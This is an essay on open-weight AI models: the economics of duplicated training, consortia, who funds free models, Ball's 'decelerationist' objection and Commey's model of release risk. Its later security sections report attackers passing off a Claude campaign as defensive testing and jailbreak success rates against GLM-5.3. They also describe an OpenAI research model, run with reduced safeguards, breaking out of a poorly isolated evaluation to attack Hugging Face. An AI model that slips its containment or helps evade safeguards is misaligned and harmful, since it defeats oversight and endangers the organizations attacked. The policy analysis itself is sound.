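Only the split between 20 and 80 comes from evidence. The five labs, their equal budgets and the value of d are invented, and nobody seems to have measured d. The saving from recipes, (N − 1)Rd, is proportional to d. If only a fifth of the experiments were common to all, the labs would save 64 instead of 160. If experiments made up half of each lab's costs, as in the earlier Ai2 study, and half of them were common, the saving would be 100.

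Publishing weights lowers the total only if some labs then decide not to train. If three of the five fine-tuned a published model instead, the other two would spend 200, and the three would pay only for fine-tuning. This is most likely among companies that need a good model but gain little from having a distinctive one. The many Chinese companies that train their own despite the free alternatives suggest that weights don't always have this effect. (The table also leaves out distillation, which would let a lab replace some of its own work with a published model's answers.)

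The later a recipe is published, the less duplicated work it prevents. If two of the five labs had run the common experiments before anyone published, the total would be 380 instead of 340. A recipe published a year late may teach students and newcomers a great deal but save the leading labs almost no work. Recent recipes from frontier labs are therefore the most useful for avoiding duplicated work, but they are also the ones those labs have the strongest commercial reasons to keep secret.

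### The $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software

Supporters of open models sometimes cite a much larger number. In July, the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argued against restricting open-weight models, citing research by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou that valued open-source software at $8.8 trillion. Nagle also co-wrote the study of open models' prices on OpenRouter.

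Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, explains how Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou reached the number. They first estimated that hiring programmers to rewrite the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. They then estimated the cost if open-source software did not exist and every company had to write its own copy of each package it used. A package that cost $1 million to write and had 3,000 corporate users would add $3 billion to the total. According to The Decoder, they counted users by combining a survey of the code inside companies' products with data on the software behind websites. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion around the main estimate.

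The $8.8 trillion total is about 2,100 times the cost of writing the software once, so nearly all of it comes from the assumption that every user would rewrite it from scratch. Whitacre objects that if open-source software disappeared, other companies would write replacements and sell them. In an appendix, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou do consider a case in which one firm rebuilds the software and charges for it, and they estimate only $177 million. That figure is also doubtful, since it is much less than the cost of writing the software even once, but companies clearly would not have to pay $8.8 trillion.

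Applied to models, the same method would give even stranger results. If 10,000 companies downloaded Olmo 3, and each would need $16.7 million of computing to develop it again, the release would be worth $167 billion by that method. But hardly any of those companies would ever train a language model. They would otherwise rent one, so the release is worth what they save by not renting, plus whatever control they gain.

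An open model may be out of date within a year, while a good software library can stay useful for decades. Users of open-source software also find and repair its bugs, which spreads the cost of maintaining it. Lambert points out that open models have no comparable process. A user who discovers a flaw in Qwen can report it or train a corrected version, but nobody can merge thousands of such corrections into the next Qwen as they would merge changes to a program. The developer therefore bears nearly all the cost of improving the model.

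The software estimate is more relevant to the tools used in training. If every lab wrote its own program for running reinforcement learning on thousands of chips, the labs would repeat a good deal of work. A shared program would avoid that duplication, much as shared web software does. But the saving probably depends more on how many labs would otherwise write the program than on how many people download it.

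### Why some duplication is useful

Economists who study research races argue that when the first company to make a discovery gets most of the profit, each company has a reason to spend heavily to finish slightly ahead, which leads to wasteful duplication. If a rival would have made the same discovery a month later, the public gets it only a month sooner, however much the winner earns. Publishing the result at least lets the other companies stop looking for it.

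But nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Suppose five labs try different approaches to a problem, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five follow the same approach and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20% for the same spending. Work that looks duplicated may therefore be several different attempts, and combining them into one project could eliminate the one that would have succeeded.

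A joint project could try all five approaches itself. If it tried them one at a time and stopped after the first success, it would need an average of 3.4 attempts instead of five, but the work could take up to five times as long. In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson analyzed this trade-off between the cost of parallel research and the value of speed. A single project also has to choose which approaches to fund, and its leaders may reject an idea that an independent lab would have pursued.

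Labs in different circumstances seem to explore different ideas. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips has pushed labs such as DeepSeek toward risky ideas for using less computing power, while richer labs can't as easily gamble an enormous training run on an untested method. One of DeepSeek's ideas, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the major advances, including the first reasoning models, came from labs with plenty of computing power. That is a reason for large budgets, but not for putting them all under one management.

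Publishing recipes could reduce the variety of approaches labs try if everyone copied the latest successful model. This may already be partly happening, since Lambert reports that DeepSeek sets the technical direction for other Chinese labs. But labs that work in secret can all try the same bad idea without knowing it. Reports that included failures would help them try different ideas. Most technical reports focus on what worked, which encourages imitation more than it prevents repeated mistakes.

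Everyone who builds on a shared model also inherits its faults. In 2014 the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source security library, exposed hundreds of thousands of websites at once. A similar weakness in a popular base model could affect every product fine-tuned from it, and many developers might never install a corrected version.

Shared faults also make it harder to use one model to check another. Suppose a bank has two models review its code, and each misses 5% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 1 serious flaw in 400. If they come from the same base model and miss exactly the same flaws, that rises to 1 in 20. Real models fall somewhere in between, since even separately trained ones learn from much of the same text. Models from five labs that publish recipes but make their own choices of data and design would probably share fewer faults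 than models that five labs fine-tune from one set of weights.

### The proposal for an open model consortium

In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert proposes that companies save money by jointly training one open model. Lambert says the idea took hold during a conversation with Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads the fully open model project Marin. A competitive model is starting to cost billions of dollars to train. Few companies can afford that alone, but ten or fifty could split the cost. In return, members might influence decisions such as the model's size, or get early access to prepare their software.

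A consortium reduces duplicated work only if more than one member would otherwise have trained its own model, however little each member pays. Suppose ten companies each contribute 10 toward a joint model that costs 100. If five of them would otherwise have trained their own models at 100 each, the consortium saves 400. If none of them would have, it saves nothing and adds 100 in spending. The companies may still get good value in that case, but the benefit is wider access to a model rather than less duplicated work.

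How much duplicated work a shared open model saves depends on what its developers give up, as the closest existing case shows. In March NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition with eight other companies, including Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines. NVIDIA and Mistral agreed to develop a base model on NVIDIA's computers, with other members contributing data, tests and expertise. According to the announcement, members will continue to develop their own models, and they have; Mistral and Reflection, for instance, both announced models in October. So far the coalition has added a model without replacing its members' own.

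A joint project could still reduce duplicated work by sharing what it learns. In the worked example, five labs spend a total of 500 without sharing. If they all kept training, adding a joint project that published only its weights would raise the total to 600. If all six published full recipes, the total would be 400. The labs would spend only 340 if they exchanged recipes and skipped the joint model, but the access it gives other users might justify the extra 60.

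Lambert's instinct is that a consortium would fail, because training a good model takes close integration and a clear focus, while a committee would have to serve many different needs. Members that compete with each other also have reasons to withhold their best data and methods. Lambert still thinks rising costs will make a consortium inevitable. That is too strong, since companies that can't afford their own model could instead buy a closed service, use a Chinese model or settle for something smaller.

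Joint projects can work at some scale. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Universities and public laboratories don't have to protect sales of a rival model, which probably made it easier to agree to publish everything. The project's success doesn't show that competing companies could do the same with a frontier model, even if someone were willing to fund it.

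A more modest consortium might avoid many of these problems. Its members could jointly fund expensive experiments they all need, publish the failures as well as the successes, and keep training separate models. They would forgo the large saving from a single final training run, but each could keep its own design, and a fault in one model would be less likely to appear in all the others. Members would have to choose experiments they were willing to let competitors see, such as tests of how training software performs on new chips. They would be much less likely to share a data mixture or training method that gave them an advantage.

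## Who pays for models that are given away

A company that publishes a model pays for all the training but collects nothing from most users. Economists call such a product a public good, because one person's download leaves just as much for everyone else and the developer can't exclude people who haven't paid. Markets tend to supply too few public goods, since each company considers only its own return.

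If a model costs $100 million to train, and 10,000 businesses would each gain $50,000 from it after paying to run it, the total benefit is $500 million and the model is worth making. But if the developer gives it away and captures only a tenth of that benefit through other sales, it earns $50 million and loses the other $50 million it spent on training. It would need to capture more than a fifth of the benefit to make a profit. In general, a model is worth making when its total benefit B exceeds its cost C, but a developer that captures a share s of the benefit will make it only when sB exceeds C.

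A company that has already trained a model for its own purposes faces an easier decision, because its only cost of publishing the weights is lost sales. That loss is larger when more people would otherwise have paid for the company's model.

### Why free models are harder to fund than free software

*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) explains why the abundance of open-source software is a misleading guide to open models, though both are public goods. Software projects run mainly on the labor of programmers, who contribute only their time and often gain experience and a reputation. Training a model also takes hardware and energy that volunteers can't supply. The computing for the Olmo 3 family cost $16.7 million at the price Ai2 used, excluding salaries. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, adds that if the accusations of distillation are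 right, open models depend heavily on work that closed labs paid for.

The AI researcher James Betker is almost certain that no company now releasing open models recoups their cost. In *Open Weight Durability*, he attributes the releases to temporary conditions, including overinvestment in AI, the prestige of openness, light regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. Companies used to benefit when outside programmers built tools for their open models, but Betker thinks this matters less now because models have become so similar that the same tools work with closed ones.

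Betker therefore expects a lab to stop publishing its best weights once it takes the lead. Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. It returned to them in October 2026, a few months after Lambert ranked it sixth among developers. No Chinese lab has had to make this choice yet, since even Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models when it came out.

### Nvidia and Amazon

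Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to give models away, because it sells chips that people use to run them. Its open-model program reportedly costs $26 billion, according to Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*. More than 500 technical staff work on its Nemotron models. Bryan Catanzaro, one of the three vice presidents who lead them, told Nathan Lambert of Interconnects in January that the program was a business decision and not charity.

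In that interview, Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, Catanzaro gives two reasons for the program. First, Nvidia has to decide which calculations its future chips should speed up, and that depends on details of model design, such as how precisely a model stores its numbers. AI companies spend a lot to learn what works and keep the results to themselves, so Nvidia trains its own models to find out. Second, Nvidia expects to sell more chips as more people build with AI.

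The first reason would apply even if Nvidia never published a model. Nvidia also loses few sales by publishing, because it makes its money from computer systems. Catanzaro says this is why it can share datasets and the results of expensive experiments, which a company that makes its money by selling its model would want to keep private.

Artzi and Lambert also see a defensive motive for Nvidia. If a few giant labs do most of the world's AI work, they can afford to design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. A market with many smaller developers would be safer for the company.

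Nobody outside Nvidia can easily check whether the program pays for itself. If the company keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales, it needs $52 billion in extra sales to recover $26 billion. But a customer who runs Nemotron on Nvidia chips might otherwise have run Kimi on the same chips, in which case the release adds nothing to sales. Lambert also suggested in Interconnects in April that Nvidia might pull back if Nemotron competed too well with its largest customers, or if the models became so good that Nvidia preferred to keep them to itself.

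Similarly, Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips, so it earns money when customers run the model in its cloud. A Letter a Day argues that Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support open models to protect different parts of their businesses. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic and sells it cloud services, so it loses something whenever a customer moves from Claude to Ergo. But it still has a reason to offer both, because a customer who wants a cheap open model could otherwise run Kimi on another cloud.

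### Meta and the sellers of services

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it gives up relatively little by not selling a model. Its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic have much more to lose because they depend on selling tokens. In August, Lambert predicted that publishing a strong Muse Spark model would severely slow their revenue growth. Business writers call this kind of strategy "commoditizing your complement", which means making whatever customers use alongside your own product as cheap as possible.

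The strategy gets harder to justify as training costs rise. In the March Interconnects conversation *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Lambert doubted that the strategy could work for a product that costs a trillion dollars to make. Costs are far below that now, but Meta's benefit is indirect, and the company has abandoned open models before.

Some developers are trying to charge the companies that profit from their weights. Interconnects describes experiments with licenses that claim a share of the revenue from products or hosting. Meta requires large companies to get a separate agreement, which gives it a chance to charge them too. In November Lambert argued that a shortage of chips lets hosts earn large margins even on open models. Under a permissive license, hosts don't have to share any of that money with the developer. Charging them would help pay for training, but it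 would also raise prices and reduce the public benefit.

Another approach is to publish a model and sell help with adapting it. Thinking Machines runs Tinker, which Lambert calls the most popular service for fine-tuning through an API. Betker likes this approach but isn't sure anyone can make it profitable. Lambert is pessimistic about companies that publish a model and hope to make money by installing it on customers' machines, because a closed lab could sell the same service with suitable protections.

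Openness may also help with recruiting. Catanzaro's career is an example, although it began with a programming tool and not a model. In 2006 Nvidia's chief scientist visited Berkeley and encouraged researchers to try CUDA, the company's new system for programming its chips. Catanzaro, then a graduate student, rewrote part of a machine-learning program in fifteen minutes, and it ran about two hundred times faster than on an ordinary processor. The recruiting benefit is hard to price, and closed labs can offer high salaries instead. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta.

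### Why Chinese labs give models away

Lambert thinks the Chinese labs' core strategy, much like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, is to build the best model they can. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert says these labs first published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the valuable San Francisco Bay Area market, and would have struggled to get them with a closed service.

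Moonshot has had some success with this. The venture firm Wing reports in *Kimi* that the company's annualized revenue doubled from about $100 million to about $200 million in roughly six weeks in the spring of 2026. Moonshot gives away the weights but charges for the service, and it charged more than three times as much for Kimi K3 as for its predecessor. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could host the model for people Moonshot had to turn away.

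Investors seem to be covering much of the cost of models that are given away. Wing puts Moonshot's valuation in May at $20 billion, about a hundred times its annualized revenue. Its investors must expect far larger profits later, and if they lose confidence, Moonshot will have less money for models it gives away. In April, Lambert called the finances of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu precarious and expected them to show strain in the coming years.

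The Chinese government may have its own reasons to want labs to keep giving models away. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the analyst Ben Thompson argues that China is commoditizing a complement on a national scale. It leads in manufacturing physical goods such as robots, and cheap AI makes those goods more useful. Thompson notes that Alibaba had stopped publishing the weights of its most advanced models earlier in the year, then promised to publish Qwen3.8 Max just after Xi's speech in favor of openness. The timing suggests government influence but proves little. Artzi thinks state subsidies are likely but says outsiders probably can't determine how far the labs depend on them.

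### Ball's objection that free models slow down progress

Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, explains that Ball meant they slow AI's development, not its adoption. Ball thinks AI spreads about equally fast with open or closed models. But if a free model soon matches every expensive one, investors have less reason to pay for the next training run, and eventually only governments might be willing to fund frontier models.

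Ball wrote in June that labs have to recover their costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Suppose a lab earns $10 million a day from a new model, before the cost of training it, until an open model matches it. Raschka estimates that DeepSeek-R1 trailed closed models by 130 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64. The lab would earn $1.3 billion with the first lag and $640 million with the second, so a $1 billion training run would make money only with the longer lag. The example exaggerates the effect of open models, because rival closed labs also catch up and a model doesn't stop earning money as soon as it is matched.

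Investors seem to worry about this. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, and Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that enthusiasm for open models has made expected returns less certain. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* says the model's release added to a sell-off in technology shares, with the Nasdaq down 1.4% that Friday. But shares were already falling for other reasons, and a one-day drop doesn't show that any lab cut its training spending.

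Lambert agrees with Ball that strong open models leave closed labs with less profit to reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money. But he thinks this is good for society, because more businesses can afford AI, power is less concentrated in a few labs, and everyone has more time to deal with new capabilities. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, replied to Ball that applying AI to real problems is also a form of acceleration. In their replies, neither disputes that the frontier would advance more slowly.

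Thompson does dispute it, or at least thinks the effect will be small. A host still has to pay to run a free model. Thompson thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably have some of the lowest costs for a given quality of answer, and that their prices are high mainly because computing power is scarce. If three suppliers have costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit and customers need all three, the price settles near $20 and the lowest-cost supplier earns about $10 a unit. Thompson also expects sales to grow faster than training costs, so the labs could lower their prices and still prosper.

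That is a forecast, and a low-cost supplier can still earn too little to fund an expensive training run. But OpenRouter's figures support Thompson so far, since spending on closed models there kept growing quickly in 2026 even as open models came to process most of the tokens. Closed labs might have earned even more without open competitors, but they were not losing their customers.

In *Open-source communism*, continuouswritting offers a weaker reply, comparing weights to programming languages. Google and Microsoft give their languages away and have had no trouble raising money. But those languages cost very little compared with the products they support, while training is one of an AI lab's main expenses.

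Ball has an obvious interest in the matter, but in the March conversation with Lambert, Ball called open models an "insurance policy" against government control of AI and worried that nobody had worked out how to pay for them. The objection is much stronger against some releases than others. When Amazon published Ergo, customers could already download a better model from Moonshot, so Ergo probably put little pressure on frontier labs' prices. Free weights for Claude Fable 5.2 would have put far more pressure on those prices.

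### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

In the United States, much of the money for open models comes from Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been their most powerful supporter.

Two days later, Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, called the resignation a major setback. Nvidia still had a financial interest in open models, but he considered them one of Huang's ambitious personal bets and thought the funding would "very likely dry up". Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the departure could weaken open models and help OpenAI and Anthropic.

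Kress tried to reassure people on November 17, when Nvidia reported its quarterly results. *英伟达最新表态* (IT168, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Kress repeated the company's commitment to open models. Nvidia also appeared to be going ahead with its $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, agreed in September. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the board ruled out Huang's return that same day. Six days later, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

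Huang is therefore chief executive again, but Nvidia said in its announcement that independent directors would finish investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board consulted senior US officials before the vote and said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk.

Eleven days were too few to test Lambert's prediction, and Nvidia announced no cut in funding. Catanzaro's account suggests that much of the program would have survived a cut, since Nvidia needs models to design its chips. Free datasets, support for other developers and other work that helps outsiders are easier to cut. Nvidia's partners depend on it for more than money. The Nemotron Coalition trains its base model on Nvidia's computers, and once the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own the main website where people publish open models.

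### What philanthropy and governments could fund

Lambert said in March that Ai2, where he then worked, had a budget on the order of $100 million and could train decent models with it. He thought that raising that much for another such lab would mostly mean befriending a billionaire. The ATOM Project's target is 10,000 leading chips, which would cost about $175 million a year at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, before salaries and data.

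This would pay for a serious research lab, but probably not for models that keep up with Anthropic's, since competitive models are starting to cost billions to train. More money might not be enough. Patel points out that Meta, xAI and DeepMind have at times fallen behind the Chinese labs despite outspending them. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Lambert argued earlier that doubling or tripling Ai2's computing for pretraining would produce a meaningfully better open American model, but that it would be hard to move enough talented people into a government-backed lab.

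Lambert also suggests a consortium of companies, though it would avoid duplicated work only if members stopped training their own models. Ball adds sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds, which manage trillions of dollars, as possible funders. The United Arab Emirates already supports open models through its university system. Ball would dislike a single global consortium, and Lambert thinks it would produce worse AI.

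On August 7 the US Department of Energy announced the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a plan to develop open-weight models for scientific research with companies, national laboratories and universities, according to Sina's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). It is part of the Genesis Mission, the department's effort to build a computing platform for science.

Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium. These contributions support the consortium's scientific work in general and aren't set aside for open models. They also come from some of the companies whose commercial interests public funding might be expected to balance.

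The government's own contribution is disputed. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. If money for open models did come from other research grants, the public benefit would be smaller by whatever those grants would have produced.

### What to expect from companies and what to fund publicly

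A private lab has to fund the models it gives away, however much they benefit the public. Nvidia and Amazon can reasonably publish strong models if they sell enough computing to go with them. Anthropic has no comparable business to make up for the sales it would lose by publishing its best model, so appeals to the public benefit are unlikely to persuade it to do so. It could more easily afford to publish small models, useful datasets or a model it is about to retire.

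Public money does the most good when it funds work that companies have the least reason to pay for. If Amazon would have released Ergo anyway, a government that spends $1 billion on a similar model adds little except some protection against Amazon changing its mind. Complete training recipes, records of failed experiments and models for neglected languages are better uses of public money. Many people could use them, but a company would struggle to earn anything from them and might help its competitors by publishing them.

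A government could also pay for the release of a model that already exists. In 1839 France gave Louis Daguerre a pension for his photographic process and then published it for anyone to use. A similar deal with an AI lab would only have to cover the profits the lab expected to lose, which might be modest for an older model. But the public would also gain less from an older model, since free models may already be as good.

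A public program would be more dependable if it committed to funding several labs for a few years each. The labs would duplicate some work, but a resignation at one company or a change of government would be less likely to end the whole effort. A few hundred million dollars a year could support two or three labs of Ai2's size. Matching the frontier would take billions, and the case for spending that much is weaker because most users can already rent a good model cheaply.

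## When the capability that spreads is dangerous

Criminals and hostile governments can download an open-weight model just like anyone else, no matter who funded it. This is a problem for both the geopolitical and the public-benefit arguments for release, because both depend on many people using the model. How much harm results depends largely on what attackers could have done without it.

### Recall, safeguards and monitoring

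A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them or stop users from training away its refusals. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, filter requests and ban accounts, since these measures depend on controlling access.

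Monitoring can help even when refusals fail. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about thirty organizations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the operators disguised the work as defensive security testing and delegated an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical steps to the model. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers were using its service, and could not have seen it if they had been running downloaded weights.

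A model is riskier with open weights than behind a service, but whether to release it depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what substitutes already allow. Suppose 100 criminal groups would use a new American model, and 90 of them could do the same work with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The marginal risk is the harm the other ten could do with the model, plus any extra damage the 90 could do with a better tool.

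Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues against restricting American developers. He told Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that once capable models are freely available, such restrictions are unlikely to keep comparable ones from malicious people elsewhere. Because this argument depends on open substitutes, it is much stronger for a model like Amazon's Ergo than for one with no open equivalent.

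One model can substitute for another only if it can do the same harmful task and the attacker can get it. Overall scores don't establish the first condition, because a model may match another at finding flaws in software but not at breaking into a network. The second depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency might steal a closed model's weights, but a lone criminal probably can't.

### Commey's model of who has to wait

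*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these differences mathematically. In its scenario, a lab already has an AI model useful for both attack and defense, and three groups would use it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, have the means to look for a substitute if the lab withholds the model. Opportunistic adversaries mostly act only when access is cheap and easy. Defenders are the many scattered software maintainers and organizations that find and fix weaknesses.

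The lab has four choices. It can control access by offering the model only through its own service or to approved users. It can give selected defenders a head start and publish the weights later. It can publish the weights immediately with default safeguards, or immediately with minimal restrictions.

If the lab controls access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at their own constant rate λ. The chance that a group has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. The rate is the sum of the rates for all possible routes, including theft, distillation, buying access through intermediaries and a release by a foreign lab. If theft had a rate of 0.50 a year and distillation 0.45, their combined rate would be 0.95. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05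 and 1.43 years.

Immediate release gives everyone the capability at once. By year t, it has therefore made a difference only to people who would still have no substitute:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group. If it is equally useful to all three, with q = 1, the results after one year are:

| Group | Rate of finding substitutes, per year | Chance of having one within a year | Capability added by release |
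| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | close to 0 | close to 0 | nearly 1 |

If a capability is equally useful to sophisticated adversaries and defenders, withholding it favors the adversaries whenever they find substitutes faster, even over the long run. At the discount rate Commey uses, which gives later years less weight, controlled access leaves adversaries with the capability for 73% of the weighted time and defenders for 67%.

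Release gives defenders a modest advantage, which shrinks if the model helps attackers more than defenders. Commey's baseline already assumes that it does, setting usefulness at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Release then adds 0.43 for the adversaries and 0.47 for the defenders.

### Why faster adversaries don't settle the choice

Opportunists gain the most in the table. Suppose a unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. Defenders gain 0.11 more than those adversaries, so after one year, release reduces total harm only if opportunists cause less than about 11% as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries do. Most opportunists are less skilled, but there could be very many of them, and nobody has measured the harm they would do. The comparison also leaves out benefits of release such as lower prices,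 and the lasting disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights.

Withholding a model also delays sophisticated adversaries, even if it delays defenders longer. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, so release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. This might happen where the defenders are large companies that can easily buy access to a rival service.

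If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one doesn't limit that state's capability but may still deprive defenders of a tool. This applies to the Chinese government and any American model that is no better than Kimi. In such cases, release is better if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the harm from added opportunistic misuse, outweigh the one-time loss of the ability to withdraw the model, spread over time.

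To compare all four policies, Commey adds the benefits of access, the losses that can't be reversed, and a harm function in which large gaps between attackers and defenders are disproportionately harmful. In the table of results, scores closer to zero are better, and the units have no meaning outside the model.

| Policy | Score at baseline | Share of 2,048 cases in which it was best |
| --- | --- | --- |
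| Head start for selected defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At baseline the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years, but Commey capped the head start at two years and warns against reading the length as a recommendation. For the last column, Commey varied thirteen inputs. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. With wider ranges for all the inputs, safeguarded release was best in 33.4% of cases and controlled access in 32.3%.

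Commey chose these inputs for illustration, so the shares are not probabilities and can't determine what a lab should do. The model is more useful for identifying what a lab should measure. It also supports including safeguards even if experts can remove them. Under the baseline assumptions, these safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%, which makes safeguarded release much better than minimally restricted release.

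### How soon an open substitute arrives

Cybersecurity has the best evidence on how quickly open models catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open models trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that ranged from beginner to expert level. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

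The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A full run cost about $85 with Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also have no defenders, so success in them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

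Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better a few weeks later. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American test, it reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models managed to run an attacker's code through about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 through none. (The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have done the same.)

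Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further in August. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated, complete exploits by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such exploits. In their simulated tests, attackers got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the British and American testers also found that safeguards did little to hinder earlier Chinese models.

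These short gaps change what Commey's results mean. In Commey's model, each group finds its substitute independently, but a Chinese open-weight release reaches defenders, governments and opportunists on the same day. Suppose an American lab withholds a model and Zhipu publishes an equivalent five months later. Publishing the American model at the start would have given everyone access five months earlier, but after a year it would have added nothing, even for opportunists.

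Almost all of the marginal risk of the American release, and much of its benefit, would therefore come from those five months. Attackers may do lasting damage before defenders can respond.

Some attackers would also need time to use a published model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so most opportunists would have to rent access to it from a hosting company, which could monitor and ban them. A state agency or a rich criminal group could avoid that by running the model on its own chips.

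### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest example of open weights helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, which suffered a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from being sent outside the company during the analysis.

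The case supports Commey's concern that restrictions can slow defenders more than attackers. But Hugging Face added that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack. That model doesn't have to be public. Commey suggests that responders could keep an approved model on their own machines, or that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer restrictions and careful logging.

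GLM-5.2 was also good enough for the job despite being months behind the frontier. A stronger American open model would have added little for Hugging Face, though it could help a public agency that won't use Chinese models.

OpenAI's investigation found that the attack came mainly from one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards during a security evaluation. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the poor isolation of the test environment and the decision to reduce the safeguards. Keeping weights private prevents outsiders from running a model, but the developer still has to contain it.

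### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic tried a staged release with Mythos Preview. It gave trusted defenders access first through a program called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic did not publish the weights, but a lab could give defenders a similar head start before an open release.

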